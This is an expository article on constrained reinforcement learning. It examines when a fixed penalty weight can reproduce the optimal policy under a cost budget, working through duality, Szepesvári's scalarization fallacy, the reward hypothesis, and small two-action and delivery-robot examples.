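# When a fixed penalty weight can reproduce a cost-constrained optimal policy

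## What it means for a penalty weight to reproduce a budget

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to maximize a numerical reward. The reward often omits something the designer cares about. For example, a delivery robot rewarded for speed may knock things over on the way. The designer can measure the damage with a second number, the cost, and there are two common ways to include it in the agent's objective. Under a *budget*, the agent maximizes reward while keeping its expected cost at or below a limit d. Under a *penalty*, the agent maximizes reward minus λ times cost, where λ is a fixed number, without a limit on cost.

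Penalties are popular because they fit into training software built to maximize a single number. Limits have a different advantage, which is that an outsider can check whether the finished agent meets them. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, point out that lowering λ relaxes a safety requirement just as raising d does, but can look like routine tuning. It is therefore useful to know when some λ produces the same policy as the budget. That depends on the problem and on how strictly one defines "the same".

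### The two problems

The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and chooses an action. The choice yields a reward and a cost, and chance picks the next state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and action. A *policy* π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state; it is deterministic if all these probabilities are 0 or 1. Later rewards and costs count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay, so every policy has an expected total reward and an expected total cost:

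R(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

The expectation E averages over randomness in the environment and any randomness in the policy. C(π) is therefore an average over many runs, so a policy can keep C(π) within a budget and still exceed that budget in some runs.

The *constrained problem* is to maximize R(π) among the policies with C(π) ≤ d. A Markov decision process with one or more budgets of this kind is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. The *penalized problem* is to maximize R(π) − λC(π) over all policies, for some fixed λ ≥ 0. (Much of the literature minimizes a loss, or requires a safety score of "at least" some level. A change of sign turns those versions into this one.)

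Because sums and expectations are linear, R − λC is the expected total of a single per-step reward, r − λc. For a fixed λ, the penalized problem is therefore an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem and standard methods apply, as *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes. The limit d no longer appears in the problem, only λ, the amount of reward deducted per unit of cost.

Policies in this sense have no memory, but they can achieve every combination of reward and cost that policies with memory can. Szepesvári (2020) shows this in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* using the *occupancy measure*, the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each state–action pair. Multiplying each pair's share by its reward and summing over all pairs gives (1 − γ)R(π), and doing the same with costs gives (1 − γ)C(π), so reward and cost depend on the policy only through these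 shares. For every policy with memory, there is a memoryless policy with identical shares. In each state, it picks each action in the same discounted proportion as the original policy does there. In states that the original never reaches, it can take any action.

Different policies can thus have the same R and the same C. Nothing in either problem distinguishes them, so they count here as the same answer.

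### The frontier and the sliding line

Each policy can be plotted as a point, with its cost on the horizontal axis and its reward on the vertical. A budget d rules out every point to the right of d, and the constrained optimum is the highest point that remains, at height P(d). A larger budget allows more policies, so P(d) never falls as d grows. This curve is the *reward–cost frontier*. Geoffrion (1970), in *Duality in Nonlinear Programming*, called the same object the "perturbation function" and used it to develop the theory of multipliers without calculus.

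In the penalized problem, all points with the same value k of R − λC lie on the line R = k + λC, which has slope λ, and a higher line means a better penalized value. We can solve this problem by sliding a line of slope λ down from above all the points until it touches at least one. The policies it touches first are the maximizers. When λ is large, the line is steep and first touches the points towards the left, which are low-cost policies. When λ = 0, the line is level and first touches the highest point, whatever its cost.

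Write M(λ) for the best penalized value, which is the height at which the resting line crosses the vertical axis. Above the budget d the same line has height M(λ) + λd. No policy lies above the line, so

P(d) ≤ M(λ) + λd for every λ ≥ 0.

Every penalized problem therefore gives an upper bound on the reward achievable within the budget. The smallest of these bounds may still exceed P(d), and the difference is the *duality gap*. The weight that gives the smallest bound is the *Lagrange multiplier*. Where the frontier is smooth and concave (it never gets steeper as the budget grows), the multiplier is the frontier's slope at d, which is the extra reward per unit of extra budget. *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization*, a textbook appendix, derives this and calls the multiplier a shadow price, the most that one should pay for a little more of the resource.

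### From a penalty to a budget

One direction always works. A policy that maximizes R − λC is also the best policy for a certain budget, namely the cost that it incurs itself. This is the main theorem of Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*. To prove it, let π′ maximize R − λC and let π be any policy that costs no more than π′. Then

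R(π) ≤ R(π′) − λ[C(π′) − C(π)], because π′ maximizes R − λC,

and the right-hand side is at most R(π′), because neither λ nor the bracket is negative.

The proof does not require smoothness, concavity or randomization, so Everett allowed any real-valued objective over any set. In the picture, once the line rests on a point, any higher point lies further to the right.

Everett described his method as "fail-safe", meaning that any solution it finds is a true one, though he granted that it might find none. Two years later, *Letters to the Editor* (1965), in the journal that had published the method, disputed the label. The letter argued that on simple problems with a non-convex objective, each multiplier problem can be solved immediately, but there is no apparent way to combine the solutions into even a rough answer to the original problem. Everett's theorem still holds, because it guarantees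 only that solving the multiplier problem for a given λ also solves the constrained problem for some budget. But the designer starts with a particular budget d, which may not match any λ.

### From a budget to a penalty

Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, wrote that for many problems of practical interest, no suitable λ exists for a given d. They also stated two conditions that the policy and weight must satisfy. The policy must maximize R − λC, and it must cost exactly d if λ is positive or at most d if λ is zero. The zero case covers budgets large enough that they don't constrain the choice of policy. Any policy that meets both conditions for some λ is optimal for d.

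Whether such a λ exists is a separate question from how to find it. Everett's paper suggests guessing a weight, solving the penalized problem, comparing the resulting cost with d, and guessing again. For a neural network, each guess requires a full training run. In an experiment that Ramirez and colleagues replicate, which required at least half the parameters to be zero, the search took seven runs.

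"Reproducing" the budget can mean any of the following.

A *value match* occurs when M(λ) + λd equals P(d) for some λ, so that the resting line passes through the frontier at d. The term also covers the limiting case where no single λ gives equality but M(λ) + λd approaches P(d) as λ grows without bound. A value match gives the designer the optimal reward under the budget, but not necessarily a policy that earns it.

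*Containment.* For some λ, a constrained optimum is one of the policies that maximize R − λC. Other policies may tie with it.

*Recovery* means that for some λ, every policy that maximizes R − λC solves the constrained problem. Only this sense lets a designer give the reward r − λc to any competent optimizer and use whatever policy it returns.

Recovery implies containment, since if all the maximizers solve the constrained problem, at least one constrained optimum is a maximizer. Containment in turn implies a value match if the constrained optimum π* spends its whole budget, because then M(λ) + λd = R(π*) − λd + λd = P(d). Neither implication holds in reverse, though containment and value match are hard to pull apart. Suppose that equality holds at an actual λ and not just in the limit. Since π* costs at most d,

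R(π*) − λC(π*) ≥ P(d) − λd = M(λ),

and nothing exceeds M(λ), so π* is a maximizer and containment holds after all. The same line forces λ(d − C(π*)) to be zero: either the weight is zero or the optimum spends the budget exactly. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives this fact for CMDPs under its usual name, complementary slackness. Only a match in the limit is truly weaker than containment.

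The ordering has one exception, which can arise when an optimal policy leaves part of the budget unspent. If the frontier is concave, there is still a value match in this case. Once a concave frontier is level, it stays level for all larger budgets, so the budget is not binding and λ = 0 gives a match. But a frontier can also rise in steps, for instance when policies may not randomize. At a budget between two steps, a penalty can recover exactly the right policy without a value match, because every bound M(λ) + λd stays above P(d).

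Much of the apparent disagreement about penalties comes from using "equivalent" in different senses. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that a CMDP with bounded rewards has no duality gap if some policy stays strictly inside the budget, and concludes that the constrained and penalized problems are equivalent. Szepesvári objects to trying to recover the constrained optimum by finding the optimal multiplier and solving the penalized problem. He calls the argument for this "seriously flawed" because the constrained optimum is only one of many maximizers of the penalized problem, and the others need not respect the budget. His objection is compatible with the theorem, which establishes only that the two problems' optimal values match.

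"Equivalent" is also used when no weight is fixed. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the constrained problem equivalent to maximizing over π the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of R(π) − λ(C(π) − d). This is correct, but the minimum is taken after the policy is chosen. It equals R(π) for a policy within budget and minus infinity for one that overspends, because λ can grow without limit. A designer who fixes λ in advance cannot impose this unlimited penalty.

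### What can break each sense

If the frontier is not concave, even the value match can fail. Suppose the frontier dips below the straight line between two of its points. A line lowered from above, whatever its slope, meets other points of the frontier before it reaches the dip. *The method of Lagrange multipliers*, a set of Cambridge course notes, proves that some λ gives a value match at d if and only if a line of slope λ passes through the frontier at d and never runs below it. In multi-objective optimization, policies that such a line can touch are called "supported" solutions, and *Saliency-Aware Regularized Quantization Calibration for Large Language Models* (2026) warns on these grounds that the equivalence of constraint and penalty "is not automatic".

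Dips are also hard to predict. Ramirez and colleagues observe that predicting one requires knowing the frontier around d, which means solving the constrained problem first. A dip can also come from how the problem is stated rather than from the underlying task. *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* states one small problem in two ways, with a limit on the square root of a quantity and with a limit on its square. Both versions have the same answer, but multipliers fail on the first and work on the second, because changing how the quantity is measured changes the shape of the curve. CMDPs with finitely many states and actions avoid dips when policies may randomize, since mixing two policies can reach every point on the line between theirs.

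If the frontier is straight and rising on both sides of d, value match and containment hold but recovery fails. The only line that can touch the frontier at d has the same slope as the straight stretch, so it touches the whole stretch. The tied maximizers therefore include policies that cost more than d, as well as policies that cost less than d and earn less than P(d). Adjusting λ does not help, because a slightly larger λ moves the point of contact to the low-cost end of the stretch or beyond it, and a slightly smaller λ moves it to the high-cost end or beyond.

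Convexity, the usual textbook remedy, does not remove such ties. Ramirez and colleagues prove containment for convex problems, and they get a unique maximizer when the loss is strictly convex (here, when the reward is strictly concave). In a CMDP, reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, which is enough for containment but does not guarantee a unique maximizer. Szepesvári reaches the same conclusion by noting that, in a finite problem, r − λc is an ordinary reward and so always has a deterministic policy among its maximizers. If every deterministic policy is suboptimal under the budget, then no λ can achieve recovery.

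The remaining obstacle is an infinite slope, which on a concave frontier can arise only at the left edge, the smallest budget that any policy can meet. If the curve is vertical there, no finite λ can match its slope. The bound may approach P(d) as λ grows, but the constrained optimum does not maximize the penalized objective for any finite λ. This problem disappears if some policy s costs at most d − δ, with δ > 0. If λ gives a value match at d, then R(s) + λδ cannot exceed P(d), so λ is at most [P(d) − R(s)]/δ. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) scales all values to lie between 0 and 1 and so bounds λ by 1/δ. Paternain and colleagues also rely on the existence of a policy strictly inside the budget, which is known as Slater's condition. Finite CMDPs do not need this condition, because they are linear programs in the occupancy measure, and a linear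 program with an optimal solution has finite multipliers even at the edge. Ties are therefore the only remaining obstacle for a finite CMDP whose policies may randomize.

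## A choice between two actions, where the best policy is random

Ties can prevent a fixed penalty weight from singling out the optimal policy, even when the agent has one state, two actions and one decision to make. Suppose a risky action has reward 1 and cost 1, a safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, and the budget is 0.3. A policy is a number p, the probability of taking the risky action. Its expected reward and expected cost are both p. The frontier is therefore the straight line P(d) = d up to d = 1, and is flat after that.

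The best policy within the budget sets p = 0.3 and has an expected reward of 0.3. About three runs in ten have a cost of 1, and the rest have a cost of 0.

With a penalty, the objective becomes p − λp = (1 − λ)p. If λ is below 1, the maximizer is p = 1, whose cost is more than three times the budget. If λ is above 1, the maximizer is p = 0, which earns no reward. At λ = 1 the objective is zero for every p, so all policies tie.

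The best penalized value M(λ) is the larger of 1 − λ and 0. Adding 0.3λ gives the upper bound on the constrained optimum:

M(λ) + 0.3λ = max(1 − 0.7λ, 0.3λ).

The first term falls as λ grows and the second rises. They cross at λ = 1, where both equal 0.3.

| Penalty weight λ | Maximizers of R − λC | Expected reward | Expected cost | Upper bound at budget 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | p = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
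| 0.5 | p = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 1 | every p | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.3 |
| 1.5 | p = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 2 | p = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

The smallest bound equals the constrained optimum, so there is a value match and no duality gap. Containment also holds, because p = 0.3 is among the maximizers at λ = 1. Recovery fails because an optimizer may return any policy at λ = 1 and returns a wrong one at every other weight.

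Everett's procedure of guessing a weight and checking the resulting cost does not work here. At any weight other than λ = 1, the cost is either 1 or 0, so the guesses approach λ = 1 without producing a cost of 0.3. Even knowing the right weight is not enough, because the reward r − λc does not contain the number 0.3.

The same happens at every budget strictly between 0 and 1. A fixed penalty can reproduce the optimal policy only when the budget is 0, where any λ above 1 works, or when it is 1 or more, where any λ below 1 works.

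### Raising the weight

In the two-action problem, a large penalty weight λ does not produce the constrained optimum. As λ passes 1, the policy jumps from p = 1 to p = 0 and stays there however large λ becomes, so the reward is 0 when 0.3 was available. This contradicts a remark in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) that the solution of the penalized problem converges to that of the constrained one as λ increases. The paper also proposes increasing λ only until the policy meets the budget, but this gives the same result unless the optimizer happens to break the tie at λ = 1 by choosing the constrained optimum.

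A weaker claim is true: raising λ never raises the cost of the maximizer. Let π maximize R − λC and let π′ maximize R − λ′C, with λ′ > λ. Then

R(π) − λC(π) ≥ R(π′) − λC(π′)

R(π′) − λ′C(π′) ≥ R(π) − λ′C(π)

and adding the two lines gives (λ′ − λ)[C(π) − C(π′)] ≥ 0. In a finite problem, a large enough weight therefore meets any budget that some policy can meet, but possibly with much less reward than the budget allows. The convergence theorem in the paper is also weaker than the remark. Under its assumptions the algorithm, which adjusts λ during training, reaches a policy that satisfies the constraint, and the theorem does not claim that this policy is the best one.

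In the paper's experiments, Tessler and colleagues trained six simulated robots under a 25% limit on average torque and compared their adaptive algorithm with fixed weights of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, the two smaller weights gave rewards of 2989.5 and 2462.3 but exceeded the limit, with torques of 37.8% and 40.8%. The two larger weights cut torque to about 14%, far below the limit, but reward fell to −0.4 and −2.4. The adaptive algorithm's reward was 1547.1 at a torque of 26.7%, slightly over the limit.

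This looks like the overshoot in the two-action problem, but the evidence is thin. The second and third weights differ by a factor of 10,000, and some value between them might have done well. Training a neural network also doesn't reliably find the maximizer. On the Humanoid robot, torque was higher at λ = 100 (30.5%) than with no penalty (28.6%), the opposite of what exact maximization would predict.

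### A mix that depends on where the agent starts

In the two-action problem, the optimal probability depends only on the budget. Szepesvári gives an example in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* where it also depends on the starting distribution. The example has two states, left and right. In the left state, the agent can stay, with reward 0 and cost 0, or move right, with reward 1 and cost 1. In the right state, it can only stay, with reward 1 and a cost of −1, which acts as a credit. The budget is 0. The discount factor is also 0, so only the first step counts.

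Suppose that the agent starts on the left with probability β, and that when it is there it moves with probability q. Then

R = βq + (1 − β)

C = βq − (1 − β).

The policy stays within the budget if the credit from starting on the right covers the cost of moving from the left, so βq can be at most 1 − β. Reward rises with q, so the best choice is q = (1 − β)/β, or q = 1 if β is at most one half. An agent should move from the left with probability 2/3 if it starts there 60% of the time, but with probability 1/4 if it starts there 80% of the time, even though the left state itself is the same in both cases.

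Ordinary Markov decision processes do not behave like this. They always have a deterministic policy that is optimal for every starting distribution at once. The penalized problem is an ordinary one, and its objective is

R − λC = (1 − λ)βq + (1 + λ)(1 − β).

Changing β rescales the term containing q but never changes its sign. If the agent has some chance of starting on the left, the policy that maximizes the penalized objective always moves when λ is below 1 and never moves when λ is above 1. At λ = 1, every q does equally well. The penalty therefore gives the same result for β = 0.6 and β = 0.8, although the budget requires a different q for each.

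For β between one half and 1, no deterministic policy is optimal under the budget. At β = 0.6, moving every time costs 0.2, which exceeds the budget. Never moving is within budget but earns 0.4, half of what the best random policy earns.

### The scalarization fallacy

Szepesvári uses the example to refute a tempting argument for turning a budget into a penalty. Write

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ[C(π) − d].

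The constrained optimum π* is the policy with the highest L when λ takes the value that minimizes L for each policy. It also maximizes L when λ is fixed at the optimal multiplier λ*, so it seems enough to find λ* and then solve an ordinary problem with the reward r − λ*c.

Every step before the last is valid for a finite CMDP whose constraints some policy can satisfy. Szepesvári calls the last step "seriously flawed" because it assumes that any maximizer solves the constrained problem. In the two-state example with β = 0.6, always moving and never moving are both maximizers at λ* = 1, but neither solves the constrained problem.

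He compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move with probability one third, Alice has the same expected winnings whatever she does. She should still play uniformly, because any other strategy would let Bob change his own and profit. The multiplier λ corresponds to Bob. In the two-action problem, L = p − λ(p − 0.3), which equals 0.3 for every p when λ = 1. If an opponent can choose λ again after seeing p, they can fix on a large λ when p = 1 and make L as low as they like, or set λ to zero when p = 0 and reduce L to 0. L stays at 0.3 for every λ only when p = 0.3. A fixed penalty can't respond to p in this way, so nothing singles out p = 0.3. Methods that adjust λ during learning restore this response.

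Larger problems can have the same difficulty without much randomness. Szepesvári cites a result from Eitan Altman's textbook on CMDPs that if some policy can meet all n budgets in a finite problem, then some optimal policy randomizes in at most n states. With one budget, the best policy may be deterministic in all but one state, and randomizing there is enough to prevent a fixed penalty weight from reproducing it.

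*ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) repeats the argument under Szepesvári's label, "the scalarization fallacy", but makes an exception for limits close to the lowest or highest possible cost. In those cases, according to the paper, one of the two objectives dominates and the solution closely matches that of an ordinary problem. The paper's informal argument assumes costs between 0 and a maximum B, and a learner that raises λ when cost exceeds the limit and lowers it when cost is below the limit. With a limit of 0, cost can never be below the limit, so λ never falls and cost comes to dominate the objective. With a limit of B, λ can only fall, and the learner eventually maximizes reward alone.

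Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot under various limits on its height. They report close matches at the extreme limits of 0.1 and 1.0. At limits in between, the robot alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground within a single training run.

The two-action problem fits the exception at the exact ends, since a fixed weight can recover the optimal policy for budgets of 0 and 1. A budget close to the lowest possible cost guarantees a small loss only if the frontier is not steep there. At a budget of 0.01, a weight above 1 gives a reward of 0 instead of 0.01, which is a trivial loss. But if the risky action has a reward of 1,000, the policy switches at a weight of 1,000, and the loss above that weight is 10.

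### Rewards other than a weighted sum

A designer might drop the formula r − λc and look for some other reward that singles out p = 0.3. No such reward exists on the same states and actions. Any reward function assigns some number a to the risky action and some number b to the safe one, so the expected reward is

pa + (1 − p)b = b + (a − b)p.

This is a straight line in p. It is maximized only at p = 1 if a > b, and only at p = 0 if a < b. If a = b, every policy gives the same value.

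*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves a general version for Markovian rewards, meaning those that depend only on the current state and action. Suppose each state has a non-empty list of permitted actions, and consider the set of all policies that take only permitted actions. A set of policies can be the complete set of optimal policies for some Markovian reward if and only if it has this form. Any set of this form is optimal under a reward of 0 for permitted actions and −1 for all others. Conversely, all optimal policies for a given reward agree on the value of each action in each state, so the permitted actions are those tied for best. If a policy that randomizes between two actions is optimal, both actions are on the list, so every other mixture of the two is also optimal. For the same reason, no Markovian reward makes uniform play in rock-paper-scissors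 the only optimum.

The result depends on keeping the same states and actions, a restriction Szepesvári includes in his statement of it. Suppose the environment first shows the agent a random digit from 0 to 9, and the designer rewards the risky action with 1 if the digit is 0, 1 or 2, and with −1 otherwise. The only optimal policy now takes the risk with overall probability 0.3. But the designer had to work out that probability first and write it into the reward, whereas with a budget the optimizer finds it.

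### What this means for the reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that everything we mean by goals and purposes "can be well thought of" as maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Szepesvári distinguishes two readings. One is advice to researchers to concentrate on problems with a single objective because progress there will be fastest. The other is a claim that one reward function suffices for any problem we want an agent to solve.

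CMDPs are evidence against the second reading, and he concludes that the hypothesis "appears to be limiting" unless the problem has no such constraints. He keeps a version of the first reading, recommending that simpler, single-objective problems get priority because methods for solving them can serve as components of methods for constrained problems.

Later work on the hypothesis often appears alongside this argument, but not all of it deals with budgets. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that Markovian rewards cannot express some tasks. One example has two states with two actions each, and the designer accepts every policy except the one that takes the second action in both states. Any reward that makes the three accepted policies equally optimal makes the fourth optimal too. However, the paper considers only deterministic policies, so the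 policy p = 0.3 lies outside its framework. It mentions constrained problems, citing Szepesvári, as future work.

Skalse and Abate consider budgets but use a stricter standard than recovery. They count a reward as expressing a task only if it ranks all policies in the right order. They argue that training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimum, so the reward must also compare the imperfect policies that training produces. Their constrained objective ranks every policy within the budget above every policy outside it. It orders the policies within the budget by higher reward and the rest by lower cost. They prove that no Markovian reward reproduces this ranking except in degenerate cases where the two criteria order policies identically, every policy meets the budget, or no policy has a cost below the budget. They also prove that if any Markovian reward reproduces a ranking built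 from several objectives, then some weighted sum of those objectives does too, so more elaborate Markovian rewards would not help.

This impossibility result does not by itself show that a penalty picks the wrong policy. If we add a third action to the two-action problem, with reward 2 and cost 0, then λ = 0 recovers the optimum at every budget, because no other action has a higher reward or a lower cost. Yet the constrained ranking still puts the safe action above the risky one, because the risky one exceeds the budget of 0.3, and it puts a 30% chance of the risky action above the safe one. No reward can produce both comparisons, because the first requires b > a and the second requires a > b. Skalse and Abate note that if a task is just a single deterministic policy, some Markovian reward always makes it optimal, but the randomized optimum in the original two-action problem fails even this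 weaker test.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions under which the hypothesis holds, without affirming or rejecting it outright. The paper treats a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a finite record of what the agent observed and did. It proves that a Markovian reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can represent such a preference if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms. Four are the classical von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for expected utility, and the fifth governs how preferences behave over time.

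Bowling and colleagues, citing Szepesvári, argue that constrained objectives can violate two of the classical axioms, independence and continuity. Their printed example for continuity has a small error, because it treats a history as over the limit when their example for independence only works if that history is within it. The claim is still correct, and the two-action problem is enough to show it.

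*Independence* requires that a preference between two options stay the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. With a budget of 0.3, the safe action is preferable to the risky one, which exceeds the budget. If each is mixed with an 80% chance of the safe action, the first mixture is still the safe action and earns 0. The second takes the risky action with probability 0.2, which is within the budget, and earns 0.2, so the preference reverses.

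*Continuity* requires that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be the policy p = 0.3, B the safe action and C the risky action. Any mixture that gives C a positive probability takes the risk more than 30% of the time, so it exceeds the budget and is worse than B. A mixture without C is just A, which is better than B. No mixture is therefore exactly as good as B, and continuity fails.

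Even a reward that depends on the agent's entire history cannot represent the constrained ranking, because such a reward can represent only preferences that satisfy the four classical axioms, and the constrained ranking does not satisfy all four.

Whether this is a failure of the hypothesis or a defect in budgets depends on whether goals should satisfy the independence axiom. The usual defence of the axiom is that someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a 20% chance of the apple to a 20% chance of the banana, if the other 80% is the same. A limit on an accident rate is a different kind of preference because it concerns how often something happens over many runs, so whether one more risk is acceptable depends on how much risk the policy takes elsewhere. Someone who regards such a limit as a legitimate goal has a counterexample to the second reading of Sutton's hypothesis.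 Someone who insists on independence will say that the limit stands in for an unstated exchange rate between reward and accidents, which the designer should state. In the two-action problem, though, every such rate either makes it optimal to take the risk always or never, or leaves the agent indifferent.

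## A robot with two shortcuts, and the budgets each weight can reach

In the two-action problem, no fixed penalty weight could recover the optimal policy for a budget strictly between 0 and 1. A problem with two decisions can still be solved by hand, and it has one recoverable budget in the middle of its frontier.

A delivery robot passes two junctions on every run. At one it can cut through a storeroom, which adds 6 to its reward and 2 to its cost. At the other it can cut through a crowded lobby, which adds 3 to its reward and 3 to its cost. The long way round adds nothing to either total. The robot reaches both junctions whatever it does, and these figures already include any discounting. If it takes the storeroom with probability p and the lobby with probability q, then

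R = 6p + 3q

C = 2p + 3q.

The four deterministic policies have (cost, reward) values of (0, 0) for neither shortcut, (2, 6) for the storeroom only, (3, 3) for the lobby only and (5, 9) for both. The storeroom earns 3 units of reward per unit of cost and the lobby earns 1, so an optimal policy uses the storeroom as much as the budget allows before using the lobby. The frontier rises with slope 3 up to a budget of 2, then with slope 1 up to a budget of 5, and is level after that. The lobby-only policy lies well below the frontier, since a budget of 3 allows a reward of 7.

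The penalized objective is (6 − 2λ)p + (3 − 3λ)q. The robot should take the storeroom if λ is below 3, and the lobby if λ is below 1.

| Penalty weight λ | Maximizers of R − λC | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | both shortcuts | 5 | 9 |
| 1 | storeroom always, lobby with any probability | 2 to 5 | 6 to 9 |
| between 1 and 3 | storeroom only | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | storeroom with any probability, lobby never | 0 to 2 | 0 to 6 |
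| above 3 | neither shortcut | 0 | 0 |

With a budget of 2, the best policy is to take only the shortcut through the storeroom, and any λ strictly between 1 and 3 produces it. The designer can therefore be quite wrong about the exchange rate between reward and damage and still get the best policy.

With a budget of 3.5, the best policy always takes the storeroom. This leaves 1.5, enough to use the lobby half the time, so the expected reward is 7.5. The upper bound from the penalized problem, M(λ) + 3.5λ, equals 9 − 1.5λ for weights up to 1, equals 6 + 1.5λ for weights from 1 to 3, and keeps rising after that. Its smallest value is 7.5, at λ = 1, so there is a value match. The optimal policy also maximizes the penalized objective at λ = 1, but it ties with every other policy that always takes the storeroom, however often that policy uses the lobby. If λ is slightly above 1, the robot never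 enters the lobby, which leaves 1.5 of the budget unused and lowers the reward by 1.5. If λ is slightly below 1, the robot always uses the lobby and exceeds the budget by 1.5.

Every weight except 1 and 3 recovers at least one budget, but together the weights recover only budgets of 0, 2, and 5 or more.

### Why the frontier has corners

The same pattern holds in every problem with finitely many states and actions. To see why, it helps to work with occupancy measures instead of policies. Write ρ(s, a) for the discounted share of time that a policy spends in state s taking action a, μ(s) for the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′, a′) for the probability of moving to s after taking a′ in s′. Every policy's shares satisfy one balance equation per state:

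Σₐ ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s | s′, a′) ρ(s′, a′).

The left side is the share of time spent in s. The right side splits that share into runs that start in s and arrivals from earlier steps. Conversely, as Szepesvári notes in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, any non-negative numbers that satisfy these equations are the occupancy measure of some policy.

Finitely many linear equations and inequalities therefore describe the set of occupancy measures. Since the shares add up to 1, the set is bounded, which makes it a polytope, a flat-sided solid with finitely many corners. The robot's polytope is a square with coordinates p and q, and its corners are the four deterministic policies.

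The corners are always exactly the occupancy measures of deterministic policies, according to Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*. We can show one direction, that every corner comes from a deterministic policy, by counting. A corner of a set of this kind has at most as many positive numbers as the set has equations. States that the policy never visits contribute only zeros, so we can drop them along with their equations. If k states remain, there are k equations, so at most k shares are positive. Each of the k states must have at least one positive share, so each has exactly one, and the policy takes a single action there.

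Reward and cost are linear in ρ, so the constrained problem is a linear program:

maximize Σ r(s, a)ρ(s, a)

subject to the balance equations, ρ ≥ 0, and Σ c(s, a)ρ(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)d.

Plotting the cost and reward of every policy projects the polytope linearly onto a plane, which gives a polygon. The robot's polygon is the parallelogram with corners (0, 0), (2, 6), (5, 9) and (3, 3). The reward–cost frontier follows the polygon's upper boundary from its lowest cost to its highest reward and then stays level, so it is concave and made of finitely many straight pieces. Each of its corners is the cost and reward of some deterministic policy.

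### Only corners are recoverable

A budget is *binding* if a larger one would allow more reward. A fixed weight can recover a binding budget d only if the frontier has a corner at d.

To prove this, suppose that some λ recovers d. The maximizers of R − λC form either a single corner of the polygon or a whole edge of slope λ. If they formed an edge, every point on it would solve the constrained problem and so have reward P(d). The edge would then be level, so λ would be 0 and P(d) would be the highest reward of any policy, which means the budget would not be binding. The maximizers therefore form a single corner, with reward P(d). Its cost must be exactly d because the frontier is concave and still rising at d, so any policy with a lower cost has a lower reward.

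The converse also holds. At a corner where the slope drops from a to b, every λ strictly between b and a makes that corner the only point of contact. At the lowest achievable cost, every λ above b does the same.

For a budget between two corners, the designer can choose a weight that selects the lower-cost corner and accept the loss. The loss is the slope of the edge times the unspent budget, or 1 × 1.5 in the robot's case. It is small when corners are close together, but adding states does not necessarily bring them closer, because new corners come from variety in the ratio of reward to cost. Suppose we replace the lobby with a hundred small lobbies, each with reward 0.03 and cost 0.03. The robot now has 2¹⁰¹ deterministic policies instead of four, but the frontier is unchanged because every lobby has the same ratio.

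The hundred lobbies also show that recovery can fail even when the best policy is deterministic. With a budget of 3.5, taking the storeroom and fifty particular lobbies is optimal, with a cost of exactly 3.5 and a reward of 7.5. At λ = 1 this policy ties with those that take no lobbies or all hundred, and at any other weight some other policy scores higher. The policy is a corner of the polytope, but its cost and reward lie in the middle of an edge of the polygon.

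### The zero-duality-gap theorem

A robot that steers by continuous angles has infinitely many actions, so its frontier may have no straight pieces. The theorem that Paternain and colleagues proved covers such cases, for states and actions that form compact sets (closed and bounded ones). In the notation used here, it reads:

*If rewards and costs are bounded, and some policy costs strictly less than d, then the smallest value of M(λ) + λd over all λ ≥ 0 equals P(d).*

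Slater's condition requires that some policy keep its cost strictly below the budget. With several budgets, the same policy must keep every cost strictly below its budget, and each budget has its own weight.

The result is not obvious, because the problem is not convex in the policy. Averaging two policies' action probabilities in each state generally does not average their rewards. The proof averages their occupancy measures instead.

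The main step is to show that the frontier is concave. Take two budgets d₁ and d₂ with optimal policies π₁ and π₂, and let ρ₁ and ρ₂ be their occupancy measures. Pick any fraction w between 0 and 1. A coin tossed at the start of the run, which selects π₁ with probability w and π₂ otherwise, produces the occupancy measure wρ₁ + (1 − w)ρ₂, and some memoryless policy has the same one. (For continuous states and actions, the paper takes the convexity of this set from earlier work by Vivek Borkar.) Because rewards are bounded, we can exchange the infinite sum over time with the expectation, so reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure. The new policy therefore costs at most wd₁ + (1 − w)d₂ and earns exactly wP(d₁) + (1 − w)P(d₂). Hence

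P(wd₁ + (1 − w)d₂) ≥ wP(d₁) + (1 − w)P(d₂),

which is what concavity means.

For the remaining step the paper cites a standard theorem, but with one budget the argument is short. Slater's condition puts d strictly to the right of the smallest achievable budget. At such a point, a concave curve has a line of finite slope λ that touches it and never runs below it:

P(d′) ≤ P(d) + λ(d′ − d) for every achievable budget d′.

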